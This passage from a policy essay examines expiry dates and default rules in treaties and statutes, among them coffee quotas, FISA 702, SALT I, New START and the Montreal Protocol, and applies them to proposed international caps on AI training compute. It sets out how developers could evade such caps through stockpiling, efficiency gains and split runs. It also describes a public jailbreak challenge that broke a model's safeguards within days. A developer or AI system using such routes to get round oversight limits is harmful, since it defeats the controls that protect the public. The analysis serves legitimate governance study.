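These data show what states choose, but not whether end dates made their agreements work better. For evidence that they did, Koremenos relies mainly on cases. The best is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and they kept cooperating even as Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

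In July 1989 the members of the coffee cartel could not agree on new quotas, so they suspended quotas altogether, and the price of coffee roughly halved within months. The system had survived a slow shift in market power, but it stopped working when one failed renegotiation left no quotas in force. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success on the grounds that the members no longer needed it, but that is a generous reading.

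Coffee is also an easy case by the standards of Powell's condition. Brazil lost about eight percentage points of the quota in 21 years, so no single round of talks had to absorb much. Shorter terms are the obvious response to a faster shift, but they have a cost. Suppose that each negotiation costs c, and that the yearly cost of having outdated terms starts at zero and grows by k every year after signing. For a term of T years, the average cost per year is

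c/T + kT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/k). If c is 8 and k is 1, the best term is four years. If the world changes four times as fast, it is two years, and if the world changes sixteen times as fast, one year. Sooner or later the best term is shorter than the time needed to negotiate the next agreement. At that point, renegotiation can no longer keep the terms up to date by itself.

### Sunset clauses in domestic law

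Temporary laws are much older than the phrase "sunset clause". The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years. In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton defended that limit, arguing that it would make Congress debate the army again and vote on it in public. Gersen also describes a debate in the first Congress over whether an import tax should expire. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could keep the tax in force by blocking its repeal. Under a sunset clause, supporters have to get the law through both houses again, and anyone who can block a bill can end the law by blocking its renewal.

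Gersen thinks this is a good way to respond to newly recognized risks, when the first law is likely to contain mistakes and better information is coming. Some such laws have lapsed and others have been renewed. Congress let the ten-year federal ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. In March 2006, after a three-month extension and an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

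Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that legislators use the new information. Kysar argues that interest groups gather at every expiry date to defend their provisions, and that legislators profit from the repeated lobbying. American tax law had fewer than two dozen expiring provisions in the early 1990s. A later congressional list had 251, with 69 due to expire in 2010. Congress can also repeal a law that has no expiry date when the facts change. Kysar's example is the ban on foreigners with HIV travelling to the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008. But the repeal took 15 years, so the example could equally support an end date.

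Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. An early AI law would usually be one or the other. The warning about lobbying still applies, because AI companies have a lot of money and a strong interest in what happens when the law expires.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is an example of regular renewal. It allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress created it in 2008 with an end date and then renewed it three times, sometimes after a short extension.

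| Year of vote | House | Senate | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | December 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | December 2017 |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | December 2023 |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |

Congress renewed the law regularly but not automatically. In 2024 an amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. If the law had been permanent, its critics would probably never have got that vote. Close votes show that the expiry date gave opponents some leverage, but not that legislators learned anything.

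In 2026 the leverage was enough to stop a renewal, after three earlier renewals had succeeded. Congress had moved the deadline to June 12. A week before it, a procedural vote failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported.

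Lawmakers had long warned about the danger of a lapse, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) describes a debate over what a lapse would mean. One reason is that the law lets surveillance programs continue under approvals that a special court has already given, which last up to a year. This protects against an accidental gap, but it also makes missing the deadline less serious, so legislators have less reason to agree in time.

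### SALT I: a freeze that outlived its term

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) at about the number each side already had or was building. The United States was limited to 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union to about 1,618. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each had to retire older launchers to reach those figures at sea, so the totals came to 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union.

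The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, in 1970. Its new land-based missile, Minuteman III, carried three, and its new submarine missile, Poseidon, carried about ten. By the late 1970s the United States had put these missiles in 550 silos and 496 submarine tubes. Those 1,046 launchers could carry about 6,600 warheads without breaking the agreement.

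The Soviet Union followed a few years later with land-based missiles that carried up to ten warheads. By official American estimates, which include bombs on aircraft, the American stock of strategic warheads grew from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and the Soviet stock grew from about 2,500 to 5,000.

Negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads, but the United States did not want to give up its lead and the Soviet Union did not want to be stuck behind. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead. The two governments had frozen what they had nearly finished building and left out multiple warheads, the technology that was changing fastest. A cap on training compute would repeat the mistake if it did not account for better algorithms.

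The five-year term ended on October 3, 1977, without a successor. Shortly before, each government announced separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the other showed similar restraint. These statements were not a treaty and no legislature voted on them, but they held until the SALT II treaty of June 1979, which added limits on missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries said they would respect it, and they largely did until President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

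The freeze continued after it had legally ended because it required little sacrifice: the United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967 and had no plans for many more. Satellites also let each side count the other's silos. The two governments were also still negotiating and had already agreed on the outline of the successor, and a sudden build-up would have wasted that progress. *After the sunset*, a study of domestic temporary laws, likewise finds that they can affect behavior after they expire, including behavior that never depended on enforcement.

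The agreement was only partly durable in the sense used here. It limited the number of launchers until a successor was ready, but by then both sides had far more warheads than at the start.

### New START: an extension, a suspension and a lapse

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so it covered what the 1972 freeze had left out. Its term was ten years from February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years.

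The United States and Russia nearly failed to extend New START. The first Trump administration spent 2020 seeking a broader deal that would cover more kinds of warheads and eventually China. President Biden took office 16 days before the treaty's expiry and offered the full five-year extension. The two governments completed it on February 3, 2021, two days before the deadline. This was easier because the Senate had approved the extension clause along with the treaty in 2010 and did not need to vote again.

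In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, which had been on hold since the pandemic, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty still capped the weapons for its last three years, but neither side could use its procedures to check the other.

By 2026 the parties had used up their only extension. Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов* that Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). The treaty expired on February 5. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported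 handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement about what that successor might look like.

Those six months produced little. Mamrov reports that in July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, claimed the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and re-equip some bombers for nuclear weapons. This is only Russia's account, and it is hard to check now that inspections and data exchanges have ended. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

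On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue with the United States, with or without China (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

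Both treaties left the parties with no legal limits when they expired. In 1977 both governments had agreed on the outline of a successor and were still working on it, and they kept to the old limits. In 2026 one government thought the old deal left out the most important rival, and it declined even a one-year informal extension. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that voluntary restraint after expiry depends on whether both sides still expect and want a similar deal. A jump in AI capabilities shortly before the expiry date could easily remove that expectation.

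### What applies when talks fail

The default outcome is what applies if the parties have not agreed by the deadline. It matters even when they do agree, because each compares every offer with what it would get by holding out.

Two countries, one ahead of the other in AI, could choose among three agreements. Each caps training compute at the same level for three years and requires both countries to consent to any successor. The agreements differ only in what happens if the countries fail to agree on one. Under the first, all limits end. Under the second, the old limits stay until the countries replace them. Under the third, the cap drops to a tenth of its old level.

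Suppose a good successor would be worth 10 a year to the two countries together, and an equal split, which gives each of them 5, is on offer. The table shows what each country would get per year while it held out for something else.

| Default outcome | Leader | Follower | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 6 | 1 | the leader |
| Old limits | 3 | 6 | the follower |
| Stricter limits | 1 | 2 | neither |

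If all limits end, the leader can use its larger stock of chips at once. It gets more from the lapse than from the equal split, so it will stall until the follower offers it at least 6. The follower, which would get only 1 from a lapse, will probably have to give in.

If the old limits continue, the leader cannot use its extra chips and the follower catches up. The follower can then stall, so the leader has to offer it at least 6. This assumes that the leader is ahead mainly in computing power. A leader whose advantage is better algorithms would keep pulling ahead under the old limits and might be happy to wait.

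Both countries are worse off under the stricter cap than under the equal split, so both have a reason to settle. Lawyers call such a rule a penalty default, because it imposes terms the parties dislike to make them agree on something else. Kysar concedes that an ordinary sunset clause might work this way on Congress. The danger in an AI agreement is that one party may like the penalty. A government that wants frontier AI development stopped altogether would gain from delay, and if it had a veto over the successor agreement, it could use that veto to prolong the delay.

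#### Defaults that parties can escape

A harsh default also works only if the leader stays in the agreement when it takes effect. If the leader can end the limits for everyone by leaving, it gets 6 by doing so, before subtracting any losses that leaving causes. It will stay under the old limits only if those losses exceed 3 a year, and under the stricter limits only if they exceed 5. If the losses are too small to keep the leader in, the default is in practice no limits, whatever the agreement says.

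In 2011, the United States imposed a penalty default on itself. Congress set up a joint committee to reduce the deficit and provided for about $1.2 trillion in automatic spending cuts, which both parties disliked, if the committee failed. The committee failed anyway. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013, and then softened them in a series of later budget deals. It could do this because, as Kysar argues, a legislature can always set aside a rule that only it enforces. Countries that all dislike the stricter cap could likewise agree to set it aside.

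The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a milder expiry provision. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a conference had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to end it. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. This protected it from a failed negotiation, but also took away a future occasion for the countries without nuclear weapons to demand disarmament from those that had them.

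#### When the leader is also afraid

The leader's 6 in the table applies if the leader wants an unrestricted race. If it fears losing control of its own systems, a lapse may be worth only 2 to it. Then neither country gains from delay when the limits end, and a plain expiry date puts pressure on both. The leader would respect the old limits even with no penalty for breaking them, since 3 is better than 2. The choice of default therefore matters most when at least one powerful party believes it can win a race safely.

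Drafters will rarely know what each government believes, and those beliefs may change during the term. Continuing the old limits if negotiations fail is probably the safest choice for a first AI agreement, because it keeps some protection in place without imposing new burdens on governments that didn't vote for them. However, the follower would have less reason to settle, and the old limits may stay in force long after they stop making sense.

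### Preparing for the expiry date

Finke suggests a five-year term for the limits, but warns that companies which expect no renewal could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development. A fixed end date would also give opponents of the limits a common time to lobby.

Japan prepared to exceed the Washington Naval Treaty's limits while they were still in force. The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons, but in 1934 Japan began to design the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. It laid the keel in November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended. Similarly, the United States and Russia have stored warheads that they can put back on missiles, because New START limited only the deployed ones.

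A compute cap can have the same problem if it limits training runs but lets companies keep buying chips. Suppose a three-year cap holds every run at its starting size while one company doubles its stock of chips each year. On the day the cap ends, that company can start a run eight times as large as the cap allowed the day before. Without the cap, that growth would have come in three yearly doublings, which a bargain can survive more easily. An expiring cap could therefore cause the jump that makes rivals want to break out, and they would know the date in advance.

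One answer is to limit what companies can store up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, track new chips as they are made, and restrict research into better algorithms. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. But companies could keep running existing models, so they would still have a good reason to buy chips. Monitoring would show the size of the stock without reducing it. Only a limit on chip production or total capacity would reduce it, and that would also deprive the public of much of the benefit of the AI it already has.

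The draft's halt would last until governments could develop superintelligence safely, so developers would have no fixed date to aim for. *Contracting on Time (2005)*, a paper in contract theory, models two arrangements that get business partners to invest efficiently. They can sign a chain of fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate, or an "evergreen" contract that runs forever unless one side gives notice. An evergreen AI agreement would remove the scheduled rush before an expiry date, but a party could start a shorter rush at any time by giving notice.

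Keeping the old limits in place until governments lift them also reduces the incentive to stockpile chips. If the limits expire automatically, a company can use its stockpile as long as governments do nothing, which is usually what happens. With the old limits as the default, the company has to pay for idle chips while it waits for governments to act. Governments can weaken the incentive further by raising the cap in steps after the term ends, so that a large stockpile is of little use on the first day.

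The timing of the renewal decision is harder to get right. If governments decide in the final week, as they did with New START in 2021, nobody has time to adjust to a failure. If they decide two years ahead, a failed vote leaves time for another attempt, but it also gives every developer a reason to start preparing for the limits to end. An early decision therefore works best when the limits stay in force until a successor replaces them, because a failed vote then leads to another round of talks with no expiry date approaching.

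## Limits and end conditions that can follow the technology

Keeping the old limits in force after talks fail does little good if they no longer restrain anyone. The drafters of an AI agreement have to decide what to limit and, separately, the conditions for loosening the limit. They might cap the computing power used in a training run and agree to raise the cap once researchers can reliably control more capable models.

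A limit fails when developers can get the dangerous result without crossing it. A condition for loosening the limit fails if developers can meet it while the danger remains, or if nobody can meet it even after the danger has passed. Because training methods keep improving, a fixed compute cap in effect gets looser every year, whether or not the parties' conditions for loosening it have been met.

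### How fast a compute cap decays

Scher and colleagues, who drafted their treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather limit what a model can do. They limit compute instead, as a measurable proxy for what governments care about, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The earlier example, in which a constant cap loosened 243-fold in five years, assumed that efficiency triples each year, which is close to a well-known estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found, in a 2024 paper, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, or about 140-fold over five years.

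Several newer estimates are higher, and they vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about ten, but its individual results range from 2 to 400 and it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the cheapest model to reach each level on a set of tests. This measures how quickly followers can reproduce an ability, which is probably easier than achieving it first.

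The table shows the same calculation with Epoch AI's figures. The last column applies to a cap set at a hundredth the size of today's largest training runs.

| Efficiency gain per year | Worth of a run at the cap after two years | After five years | Years until a run at the cap matches today's largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 4× | 32× | 6.6 |
| 3× (earlier example) | 9× | 243× | 4.2 |
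| 10× (best guess) | 100× | 100,000× | 2 |
| 50× (high end) | 2,500× | about 313 million× | 1.2 |

The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations is roughly a hundredth of the largest training runs, which have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's best guess is that this ceiling would hold back today's most capable models for only two years. Over five years, the lowest and highest rates in the range give results that differ by a factor of nearly ten million, so a drafter who writes a single rate into a treaty will almost certainly be wrong.

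These estimates may overstate the decay, because some improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that ten years of progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, against a common overall estimate of 22,000-fold. Epoch AI extrapolates the paper's results to 10²³ calculations and gets a gain of about 2.2-fold a year. If this is right, a cap that stops developers from scaling up will also slow their efficiency gains.

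But Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data that larger models generate to train smaller ones. Developers could keep generating such data under a cap on new training, because the large models would still be running. In one early case, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

Progress may also have sped up this year. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone. But if better methods explain much of the change, tenfold a year may already be too low.

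### Lowering the cap to keep pace

Governments could lower the cap every year to cancel out the gains, but they would need to know how large the gains were. If a treaty cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year while methods improved tenfold a year, a run at the cap would still become about 410 times as effective over five years. If methods only doubled each year, the same schedule would leave a run at the cap about 13% as effective as at the start, and the treaty would probably ban many harmless models.

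A fixed schedule also cannot allow for a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. They worry more about such innovations than about steady progress because the innovations may come with little warning.

As training methods improve, a cap on compute has to be lowered, and eventually even a perfectly measured cap becomes too low to enforce. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the MIRI draft, can perform 10²² calculations in about a week. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited level. If methods improved tenfold a year at that scale, then after two years the same chips could achieve in a week what takes 10²⁴ calculations today. Governments would have to find and watch smaller and smaller clusters.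 *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes the end point, at which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and controlling compute no longer works.

Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues agree, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Their draft would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think this is enforceable because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. But Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers will be much less effective once AI systems can do the research. Barnett also thinks control lost through better algorithms would be almost impossible to regain, whereas a government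 that refuses inspections may later change its mind.

### Effort that moves to whatever is unlimited

Like the later SALT I freeze, which did not cover warheads, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left some weapons unlimited in number. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, with less for France and Italy. It also capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

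The navies turned to cruisers, which they soon normally designed to the legal maximum. By 1930 Japan had twelve heavy cruisers in service or under construction. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits, mainly because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of ship. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies, but it exempted surface ships of 600 tons or less. Japan then designed torpedo boats to qualify for that exemption and armed them almost like destroyers. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934 because it was top-heavy.

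The drafters of the 1922 treaty expected technical change, so they provided for a conference eight years after it took effect to consider whether new developments called for amendments. The cruiser gap stayed open for roughly the same length of time.

The treaty was still useful. Navies that shifted to heavy cruisers, which were no match for battleships, ended up with weaker ships than an unrestricted race would have given them. A limit achieves less when there are good substitutes for what it restricts, and AI developers may have better substitutes than navies did. A more efficient training run can produce the same model as a larger one. Barnett lists two other ways for developers to get around a training cap. They could split a run among many small clusters, or let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its answers without further training.

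Another substitute is to keep training a model that existed before the cap. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations each, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues therefore add a separate limit on further training of older models. That limit closes one gap, as the London treaty did with cruisers, but developers will presumably look for others.

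### Limits that the parties can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a limit that governments updated as circumstances changed. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, had committed them only to research and cooperation. The protocol added binding cuts, beginning with a plan to halve the use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. The parties then tightened the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

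They used an adjustment rule in the protocol's second article, which works as follows:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and the economics at least every four years.
2. On the basis of these assessments, a party may propose a change in the amount or timing of the cuts. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
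3. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. Under the original text, this majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Since an amendment agreed in 1990, it has had to include a majority of the developing countries covered by special terms and a majority of the other parties.
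4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, unless the decision sets another date, and no parliament has to ratify it.

The rule covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This arrangement suits a treaty that has to follow a technology, because governments consent in advance to changes in a numerical limit but not to controls on something new.

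The procedure, unchanged, would be too slow for AI. A proposal needs at least a year to take effect. If efficiency improves tenfold in that year, a cap that was right when it was proposed will be ten times too high when it starts to apply. Assessments every four years would leave the cap even more out of date. The intervals would have to shrink from years and months to weeks.

The voting rule would also need to change, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI. The politics may also be harder than they were for CFCs. Chemical companies developed substitutes that made each further CFC cut easier, but each cut in a compute cap might be harder than the last because developers would be giving up more valuable models.

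### Four tests for loosening a limit

A procedure for tightening limits does not determine when to loosen them. Finke considers a compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries, under which no signatory can switch off another's data centers, and sets out four tests for the condition under which the cap would be relaxed.

A condition is accurate if meeting it means that the parties have dealt with the risk. It has to stay accurate even though companies will try to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and others may try to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe. A condition is verifiable if everyone can tell from evidence they trust that it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if it lets a government withdraw when its view of AI changes. It has precedent if earlier treaties have successfully used something like it.

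More accurate limits and end conditions are usually harder to verify, because the state of a research field is harder to establish than a date. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care relatively more about the last three.

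Finke grades seven types of condition. The table puts the most important test first and the most accurate condition at the top:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| No condition at all | medium | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | medium | low | high | low |
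| Fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | not applicable | high | not applicable | medium |

An agreement with no end condition normally ends only if all the parties consent. Finke grades the precedent for this kind of agreement as medium, which is odd because Finke describes it as low in the discussion.

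The grades for an absence of incidents seem too high. Finke concedes that a period without incidents under the restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The parties would also have to agree on which incidents mattered, since one database lists 370 AI incidents for 2025.

A global development project would let its members slow down without losing a race to each other. But if the limits could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep them in force for everyone by staying out.

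Finke ranks progress in preparedness as the best condition. Preparedness covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand AI's effects. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge this progress. The council might estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, or check whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

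Finke describes a case that shows how hard it is to turn preparedness into a test. A developer had testers spend about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. In the public challenge that followed, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first trial its condition for loosening limits, the parties would have loosened them because of a defense that soon failed.

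Finke does not think anyone can write an adequate preparedness condition yet, and so recommends that the parties start with the restrictions and specify the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept the proposals, because an organization that decided alone might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events.

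#### If the parties never agree on the conditions

The agreement Finke proposes ends after five years unless the parties act, so the default is no limits. In the earlier two-country example, that default rewarded the leading country for delaying. A government that wants to race can reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait, without having to argue for weak conditions. Even if it accepts the extension, the parties face the same choice two years later, and Finke suggests nothing beyond that point.

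Finke offers a variation in which the consent of a chosen group of signatories is enough. This would stop a small country from blocking the rest, but it would not help if the United States and China disagreed, since any workable group would have to include both.

If the default were reversed, so that the limits stayed until the parties accepted conditions for lifting them, the government that most wanted to keep the limits would hold the veto. As a compromise, the agreement could include from the start a crude condition that would apply only if the parties failed to agree on a better one. For example, it could allow one small increase in the cap if a supermajority of the expert council approved. Neither side would like this much, so both would have some reason to negotiate. Requiring the organization's first draft by the third year would also help, since the parties would then see it well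 before the deadline.

Better training methods could also weaken a constant cap so much over the five years that the parties' vote on whether to loosen it would hardly matter. The agreement would therefore need something like Montreal's adjustment rule from its first day.

### A halt with no end date

The MIRI draft sets three compute thresholds, which would stay in place until someone changes them. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the frontier in August 2025. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10²³ calculations of further training. For any run above 10²² calculations, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need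 no permission.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General would propose changes to the thresholds, and either council member could veto them. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is far faster than the Montreal procedure, and a threshold could change on the same day someone discovers a sudden advance. The weakness is that either government could restore the old threshold after 30 days by refusing approval.

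The technical body could also test models trained within the limits to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. A fixed schedule includes no such measurement. The council could even limit the yearly production of AI chips, which would reduce stockpiling, a problem that monitoring alone does not solve.

The agreement would have unlimited duration, and its articles contain no test for ending it. Scher and colleagues separately suggest some conditions for ending it: a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They accept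 that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

Because these conditions are only suggestions, loosening the limits would depend on whether the US and Chinese governments both wanted to. They could raise the thresholds without any progress on safety, and either could block an increase even after every expert was satisfied. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

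### A pause that depends on evidence

Both of these proposals restrict AI first and require evidence before loosening the restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that reverses the order. Developers could keep building larger models, but above a compute threshold they would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would examine the models at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure development paused.

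In this treaty, the compute threshold determines which models the institutes examine, and a developer can cross it if the model passes. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number for the institutes to set and revise. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. If the institutes leave the threshold alone, efficiency gains will eventually bring dangerous models below it, and nobody will have to examine them.

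This treaty may be easier to sign, because it restricts developers relatively little unless the institutes find something alarming. It also answers the complaint that a general halt stops safe projects along with dangerous ones. But it depends on tests that researchers still regard as immature, and Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that cannot do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can do them is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer exam questions about biology, for instance, without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

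The treaty's wording leaves open what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it does. The first condition implies that a developer with inconclusive results must stop, while the second implies that it may continue. Given the state of the tests, inconclusive results could be usual, so a final text would have to say who bears the burden of proof.

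Barnett's work suggests another objection, that the evidence may come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. A developer that deletes a dangerous model may still be unable to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. Examinations during training reduce this risk only if the dangerous ability appears before the model is finished. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because they want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

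Scholefield and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments may act only after seeing concrete harm, which is why they also want mandatory incident reporting. If they are right, an evidence-based treaty is more realistic than the halt, though the halt would protect better against a sudden jump.

### Capabilities that nobody should develop

Some people reject end conditions altogether. Anthony Aguirre, as Finke reports, has argued against ever developing certain levels of AI capability. On this view, setting a condition for relaxing limits is a mistake because it gives companies a target to lobby and engineer their way towards. International law has bans of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits a whole class of weapons and has no end date, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before they came into general use.

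An agreement like that would be a definitive settlement rather than an interim one. It would also suit a ban on particular capabilities much better than a compute cap. A permanent ban on AI systems that can copy themselves and spread without human help would still target the same danger after methods improved. A permanent compute cap would miss a growing number of dangerous models while still blocking large, harmless ones. For this reason, Finke thinks capability bans might not need relaxation conditions, but notes that nobody can yet define the capabilities in a way that developers could not evade. Governments could permanently ban the few capabilities they can define and put a temporary cap on everything else.

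The opposite objection is that conditions nobody can meet amount to a permanent ban. The MIRI conditions are open to this objection because one of them requires an established consensus. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, even on which risks matter. A requirement for mathematical proof of safety would be even harder to meet, since many developers consider such proof out of reach. A government that signed an agreement with unmeetable conditions as a temporary measure could reasonably feel deceived.

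How strong this objection is depends on why nobody can meet the condition. If researchers try for decades and cannot make superintelligence safe, a limit that stays in place is working as intended. But the limit hardens if the condition is impossible to meet because its wording is vague, or because one government will never admit that anyone has met it. Raising the cap in small steps would help the parties tell these cases apart, since they would learn early whether they can agree that even a modest condition has been met. Before signing, they could also ask each government what evidence would satisfy it. If an important government cannot answer, the others should treat the limit as permanent when deciding whether to accept it.

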